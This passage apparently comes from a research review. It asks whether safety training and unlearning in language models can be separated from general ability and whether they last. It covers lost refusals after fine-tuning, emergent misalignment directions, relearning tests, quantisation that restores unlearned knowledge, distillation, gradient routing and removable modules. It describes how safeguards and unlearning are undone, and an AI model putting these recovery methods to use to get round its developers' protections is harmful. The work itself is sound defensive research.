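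To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues measured curvature using the gradients of refusals to harmful requests. The strongest direction accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals and 27% for correct answers to science questions. After training on 100 ordinary instructions, the highest curvature in the last layer's MLP output matrix rose 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science answers.

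The rise in curvature might be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its score is $1-p$. If $p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5 for a refusal token, that drop alone makes the squared gradient 2,500 times larger. This doesn't explain why curvature rose only in the last layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so the location of the rise may still be informative.

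Guo and colleagues also translated the residual stream into tokens after each layer. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. Replacing the final layer's activations with those of the safe model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This is weak evidence about where the damage occurred, because the model computes almost nothing after the final layer, so the replacement would restore most of the preference even if the damage were much earlier.

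The ease of recovery is better evidence. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing any weights. Such a phrase can't teach the model which requests are harmful, but it could make the model decline any request, so these tests need harmless requests as a control.

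Even if the routing account is right, it may not be possible to separate the routing from other abilities, because the last layers help produce every kind of answer. The standard Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen, which lost only 4.6 points after 100 examples, better than it fits Llama. LoRA protected both refusals and general ability in the short run, but the standard Llama model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000.

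### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment offers another way to look for safety-specific weights, because training on very different kinds of bad examples can produce similar misbehaviour. If the resulting weight changes share a direction, that direction might represent misalignment in general. Springer and colleagues cite work by Arturi and colleagues on parameter subspaces shared by emergently misaligned models to support their view that safety depends on a small part of weight space. In Springer and colleagues' own full fine-tuning experiments, financial and medical advice had overlap scores similar to those of openly harmful answers.

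However, compliance with harmful requests is only part of emergent misalignment. In Qwen3-1.7B, training on 100 mathematics problems raised harmfulness almost as much as training on the bad advice did, so a general loss of refusals could explain much of the effect. The difference is much clearer in Llama-3.2-3B, where full fine-tuning gave harmfulness scores of 1.38 for mathematics and 3.82 for financial advice.

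Even if misaligned models share a direction, removing it might not protect a model. When Nadaf blocked misalignment-related directions during training, the model became misaligned anyway, so other weight changes can also cause misalignment.

Directions shared by misaligned models also need to be compared with harmless training. Ponkshe and colleagues found substantial overlap even between mathematical and harmful updates, so overlap among misaligned models could reflect what all fine-tuning runs have in common. Fierro and Roger did use harmless control runs, and similarity to their "evil" direction still identified the misaligning datasets, with a few exceptions. The two findings are compatible because the two groups looked for different things. Fierro and Roger subtracted one training run from another, which can reveal a small difference that a subspace built from the strongest directions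 of a single update can easily miss.

### Whether pruning results disagree

Pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero, can seem to separate safety behaviour from general ability much more cleanly. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect. This result would contradict those of Ponkshe and colleagues only if the two studies had tested the same kind of separation.

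Single weights and subspaces can give different answers even within one small matrix. Suppose a fine-tuning update is

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the first input carries useful information and the second leads to harm. Both columns write in the same direction. A projection on the output side, which is what Ponkshe and colleagues used, has to treat them alike, but deleting the top-right weight removes only the harmful part. The reverse can also happen. If a useful mechanism reads the sum of the two inputs and a harmful one reads their difference, every weight may serve both, and only an edit to directions can separate them.

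It also matters whether the target is refusal or the ability to produce harmful content. A model that stops refusing may only have lost the link between recognising a request as harmful and declining it, as Guo and colleagues propose. The weights that hold the knowledge or skills needed for a harmful answer might be separable from general ability even if the weights for refusal aren't. Removing that knowledge or those skills might leave a model that tries to comply but gives a useless answer, and a test that counts only refusals would miss this improvement.

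Finally, removing existing weights is different from filtering later updates. Removing a small set of weights can destroy safety behaviour even when freezing those weights wouldn't preserve it during fine-tuning. Suppose the strength of refusal is the product of two weights, $ab$. Deleting $a$ stops the model from refusing, but freezing $a$ doesn't protect refusal, because fine-tuning can still change $b$. Ponkshe and colleagues cite two studies, one by Wei and colleagues, in which freezing safety-relevant weights failed to preserve safety during fine-tuning.

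### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most informative experiment would compare edits to subspaces with edits to individual weights in the same models, at an equal loss of general ability. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same requests, one with safe answers and the other with harmful answers of the same length and format. Subtracting one weight update from the other would remove much of the change common to all fine-tuning. They would then use the difference to select read and write directions for one edit and individual weights for another.

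Random directions are too weak a control, because Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that the strongest directions of an alignment update affect nearly everything more than random ones do. The controls should be directions and weights that are selected without safety data but that affect ordinary text as much as the safety edit does. Researchers would apply each edit at several strengths and measure refusals of new kinds of harmful requests, the quality of harmful answers when the model has to begin by agreeing, and abilities that played no part in selecting the edit.

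If safety is separable from general ability, the selected edits should change harmful behaviour much more than the controls do for the same loss of ability. If the two are entangled, the selected edits and the controls should change it by about the same amount. Safety might be separable at the level of single weights but not subspaces, which would reconcile Wei and colleagues' pruning result with those of Ponkshe and colleagues. Harmful skills might also be separable while refusals are not. Using the same selections to filter updates from mixed training data at every step would then show whether the parts that can be removed cleanly are also worth protecting.

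## Whether edits survive further training

If an edited model quickly regains an ability during further training, the edit probably suppressed the ability without removing it. Most evidence on how often this happens comes from research on unlearning, which is training or editing meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities.

### Hidden or removed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by supposing that a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 and the training data had said so, the trained weights would be slightly different too. Unlearning has removed the fact if the weights it leaves behind no longer depend on which year is the true one:

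$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0.$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the weights before unlearning and $U$ the unlearning process. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about $Y$ by studying the weights.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use a relearning test. They take a set of facts that give no clues about each other, make the model unlearn all of them, and split them at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$. Then they retrain the model on $T$ and test it on $V$. Retraining on $T$ can't teach the model the facts in $V$, so if it can recall them again, unlearning must have left them in the weights.

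A simple model shows why unlearned answers might return. Let the score of the correct answer to question $i$ be $k_i - s$, where $k_i$ is the strength of the stored fact and $s$ is a penalty that unlearning applies to every question. Retraining on some questions lowers $s$, which also restores the answers to the others. If unlearning had instead set every $k_i$ to zero, retraining could raise $k_i$ only for the questions it covers.

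Earlier tests mostly measured how quickly a model relearned the same facts it had unlearned. The results were hard to interpret because a model that had truly lost the facts would also learn them eventually.

### The first results

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of 20th-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's loss on the unwanted text while lowering it on other text. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disturbs the activations in some layers when the model processes unwanted text. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. They counted only unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material,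 and measured

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three kinds of knowledge. Complete removal would give a far lower rate, though not zero, because the questions had four options and a model that guesses gets 25% of them right. If the original model scored 60%, for example, the recovery rate after complete removal would be about 42%. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

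Results differed for facts that the model had learned more recently. Deeb and Roger invented names and birthdays, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Many unlearning studies use invented facts of this kind, so their results may overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining.

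The test gives stronger evidence of hiding than of removal, because retraining on some facts might not reveal the others if a method hid each one in a different part of the network. To check how serious this problem is, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while the model still answered 82% of questions about other birthdays correctly. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%, so the test can uncover fairly selective hiding. It is harder to apply to an ability such as programming, because training on one task also improves performance on others.

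### Tests on later methods

Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models could no longer answer any questions about a set of facts correctly. After retraining on a tenth of these facts, the worst-affected model correctly answered more than 60% of the questions about the rest. In most cases, some knowledge also came back after retraining on harmless data.

*BLUR* (2025) studies such accidental recovery, which resembles the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning. All of its retraining datasets reversed some of the unlearning, even though they don't contain the information needed to answer the test questions. Those that overlapped most with the unlearned material reversed the most. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that methods based on raising the loss usually suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. Zhong and Raghunathan restored some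 blocked behaviour without any retraining, which also suggests suppression.

Several newer methods are meant to last longer. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) compares its own projection-based method with existing ones. Most of the existing methods reduced accuracy on the unwanted questions to below 40% (guessing gives 35%). After five passes of training on similar but different data, accuracy rose back to about 50% with those methods but stayed below 40% with the new one.

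*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares weight updates that adjust each weight separately with updates that treat each matrix as a whole. It measures the shortest piece of an answer the model needs to reproduce the rest. With every unlearning objective, whole-matrix updates left less to extract after relearning. The best combination of objective and update type stayed close to a model that had never trained on the data. The relearning used only a tenth of the unlearned data, so this result doesn't show how the models would hold up against more retraining.

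A good score before retraining is weak evidence of durability. In one comparison in *BLADE* (2026), the new method had the best combined score for forgetting and general quality among eight methods, 0.97 compared with 0.83 for the runner-up, PDU. Both methods did worse after the models trained on the unlearned data again. This test used the same facts for retraining and evaluation, so it can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. *SoK* raises a similar objection to attacks that optimise a model's input vectors directly, because they can make a model produce information it never had. A relearning experiment needs either to evaluate the model on facts independent of those used for retraining, as in Deeb and Roger's test, or to compare it with a model that never saw the material.

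### How rounding can undo an edit

Sometimes the forgotten knowledge returns without any training. Companies often compress models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For a group of weights $w$ and $N$ bits, the simplest version rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

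Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, and unlearning changes another weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Quantizing to 4 bits gives a step size of 0.1, so both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the step size is 0.00625, so the values stay different.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how quantisation affects unlearning methods that also try to protect a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. For a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods protect other abilities by changing the weights very little, so rounding to 4 bits can undo the changes. The learning rates in three popular benchmarks are at most 0.00001,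 while Llama 3 8B's original training used a peak rate of 0.0003. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same reasoning for why 8-bit versions usually keep the edit.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found the problem again in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*. On a set of BBC news articles, the average rose from about 13% to 54%. They think this happens because unlearning leaves the model in a narrow, sharply curved region of weight space, and rounding pushes it out. Their remedy imitates rounding errors on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and updates only the layers that matter most for the unwanted text. The table gives their results for a method that raises the loss on the unwanted articles and trains normally on others. SURE, a remedy from Zhang and colleagues, makes larger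 changes to fewer parts of the model.

| Version of the model | Word-for-word recitation of unwanted articles | Knowledge of unwanted articles | Knowledge of other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| 4-bit | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| 4-bit with SURE | 21.2 | 34.6 | 32.0 |
| 4-bit with Wang and colleagues' remedy | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |

Rounding also restored knowledge that the model was supposed to keep and that unlearning had damaged. Zhang and colleagues' account explains this improvement, since rounding would largely restore the original weights. A narrow region explains only why a small change can undo forgetting. Wang and colleagues' remedy brought knowledge of the unwanted articles back down to its full-precision level, but the model still recited much of the articles' text. *KUDA* (2026) reports better results for a method that pushes the activations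 for unwanted text away from their original values. The forgetting survived both 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits.

### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that unlearning can fail to survive further training even when the model behaves almost exactly like one that never saw the unwanted data. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's next-token probabilities on both languages until the two models' predictions almost matched.

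When trained on Korean afterwards, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A third model, which started from random weights and also learned to imitate the oracle, was about as slow as the oracle. Before the Korean training, this third model and the formerly bilingual one behaved alike, but only the formerly bilingual one still had weights shaped by Korean text. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted abilities, gave the same pattern.

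Developers rarely have an oracle, but they can apply an ordinary unlearning method and then train a new model, starting from random weights, to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. This is called distillation. The new model has no opportunity to learn knowledge that doesn't appear in those outputs. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they came from, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The method can't repair poor unlearning, however. When the first model had kept less of the useful ability and more of the unwanted one, the new model learned less of the useful arithmetic and resisted relearning less well.

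Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and then repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$, for example, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 before the noise comes in. More damage made relearning slower but also required more training to repair. The strongest setting matched the durability of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

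The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, which Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. UNDO slowed its relearning of hazardous biology and hacking knowledge but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model too little to repair it sufficiently, using only 0.015% as much text as its original training. A developer with more compute could test this explanation.

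### Giving unwanted knowledge its own weights

Another response is to plan the removal before training begins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that the way ordinary models are organised doesn't allow such precise removal, and recommends filtering the training data instead. Filtering is durable, but it requires accurate labels for an enormous amount of text, and the resulting model lacks the filtered knowledge no matter who is using it.

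Gradient routing keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls where the model stores what it learns. *Gradient routing*, an introduction by the method's developers, describes it as deciding which data cause learning updates in which parts of a network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. The training then depends on the label of each text:

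| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | All | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |

For example, if the gradient on a biology text is 0.3 for a shared weight and 0.2 for a reserved one, the method replaces the 0.3 with zero, so the text changes only the reserved weight. The step in the last row of the table trains the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

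Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They then trained several models on a mixture of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

| Method | Training steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
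| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The method made training on general knowledge less efficient, by 5% according to one passage and 6% according to another. Some of the method's durability may come from the model's slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared the model with one of equal general ability trained on data with biology filtered out, the two relearned biology similarly in the later stages.

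The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. In an experiment with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. They found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates the reserved weights, probably because these have already specialised in Spanish. Leakage into the other weights shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger.

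*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports much worse results for a similar method, in which the reserved neurons learned from text that was repeated in the training data and the other neurons learned from the rest. The resulting model was worse than an ordinary one even with the reserved neurons in place, and removing them did more harm as training went on. Shilov and colleagues switched off the reserved weights when training on other text, which may explain part of the difference, since a model that always trains with all its neurons doesn't learn to work without some of them. Repeated passages may also be harder to isolate than a language or a school subject, because they have little in common apart from being repeated.

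### Several removable modules

A developer may want to remove different knowledge for different users. A vetted virology laboratory, for instance, might need a model that knows virology but not how to attack computer networks. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended gradient routing to such cases with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP, so that the output becomes

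$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core MLP, which is always on. The other $E_i$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 when $E_i$ is on and 0 when it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the module always learns. In the main experiment, the core also learned from half of these batches, although Anthropic's announcement, *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, describes it as frozen during this step. Letting the core learn from virology text improves the model's knowledge of the subject but leaves more of that knowledge in the model after the module is removed. On a fifth of the general text, GRAM also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one.

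Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Like Bushnaq and colleagues, they converted each loss into a share of an ordinary model's training compute. With its modules off, GRAM performed about as poorly on the removed subjects as models trained on filtered data, and it lost little general ability. GRAM needed only one training run to cover the five combinations they tested, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each. GRAM did make the model somewhat larger, with up to 10% more active parameters in the MLPs.

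A simpler design, which trains a core model on general text and then a separate LoRA for each subject, did about as well on these measures. GRAM did better in two harder tests. Several GRAM modules worked well together, whereas several LoRAs usually interfered with each other. GRAM also did better when labels were missing. With only half of the training data labeled, its score on the removed subjects corresponded to 60% of an ordinary model's training, compared with 85% for both filtering and LoRA. A score of 60% still represents a lot of learning, but it doesn't mean that 60% of the knowledge remains. In an experiment with children's stories, a model that had never seen one of the topics scored 65% on it, because predicting any story depends in large part on knowing ordinary English.

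Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters. Removal became more effective and more durable with size, as did filtering. But their relearning test used about half a million tokens at every model size, and a fixed amount of text has less effect on a model that has trained on more. Half a million tokens is also far less than the 13 million tokens of biology text that Shilov and colleagues needed to undo RMU completely. The results therefore apply to someone with little data. Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to achieve partial recovery, even in filtered models. They measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether later instruction training would preserve the separation between modules.

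### Transformers built to be legible

Routing makes one chosen subject removable but leaves the rest of the network as hard to read as before. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) instead tries to make the individual units understandable. Each MLP unit combines two values between 0 and 1, $A$ and $B$, which indicate how strongly two features are present. The unit computes either $AB$, which is large when both features are present, or $A(1-B)$, which is large when the first is present without the second. The values that attention moves between positions have a similar form.

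Training has to push these values towards 0 or 1, or they are hard to interpret. An obvious penalty is $v(1-v)$, which is zero at both ends. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \mathrm{var}(v),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $v$. A value that is 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half has no penalty, since $\mu(1-\mu)$ and the variance are both 0.25. But a value that is always 1 has no penalty either, and it carries no information. With too strong a penalty, many values became constant in this way and the model got worse. Oskin fixed this by also requiring each value to vary by a minimum amount.

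In the resulting model, 78% of the MLP values and 50% of the attention values responded clearly and selectively to their input, and the model predicted text as well as a conventional one. Edits to its deeper layers were 50 to 184 times more local than in a conventional model. Oskin also discouraged units from being active together, which could concentrate a concept that had been spread over 562 units in a single one. This makes a difference when removing a concept, because a spare mechanism can survive an edit, as Vigouroux and Sharkey found in their toy model. Units share fewer building blocks after this change, and Oskin did not measure whether that makes the model worse at handling unfamiliar combinations.

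A local edit may not last. If a single unit detects a concept, deleting that unit may remove the concept more completely than editing a conventional model would, but further training could teach a neighbouring unit to detect the concept again. The relearning test would be a natural way to compare the two designs.

### Who can retrain the model

How durable an edit needs to be depends largely on who has the weights. If a developer keeps them private, users can't retrain the model unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. Without such a service, the edit has to withstand only prompts and the developer's own later changes. Those changes, such as further training or 4-bit quantisation, could undo the edit by accident, but the developer can test the version it will deploy and repeat the edit if necessary.

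Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing information from a model. Suppressing it may be enough, since a model could in principle resist every harmful prompt and still know the answers. They argue for removal because nobody can try every prompt, so developers tend to overestimate how well suppression works. After removal, it matters less which prompt is used, but a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this.

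Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer check or repair the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) warns that downstream users of open models can reverse unlearning with very little fine-tuning. A method for open models should therefore be judged by how much more training it takes to restore the ability than with an ordinary unlearned model, and how close that amount comes to the training needed to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. The latter is a practical upper limit for most methods, because someone with enough text and compute can also teach the subject to a model trained on filtered data. By this standard, RMU offers little protection, while selective gradient masking and distillation come close to the limit in small models.

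Removable modules can be used in both hosted and open releases. A developer who hosts a model can switch on the virology module only for approved users, but anyone who stole the full weights would get the module too. For an open release, the developer would have to delete the modules first, as Roland and colleagues suggest.

Anthropic says in its announcement that it has not applied GRAM to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. It also says that companies currently limit access to dangerous knowledge through refusal training and through classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Shilov and colleagues say that leading developers increasingly filter their pretraining data as well. Both groups tested their methods on models much smaller than those that companies deploy, and Anthropic says that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge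 for filtering or modules to separate them cleanly.
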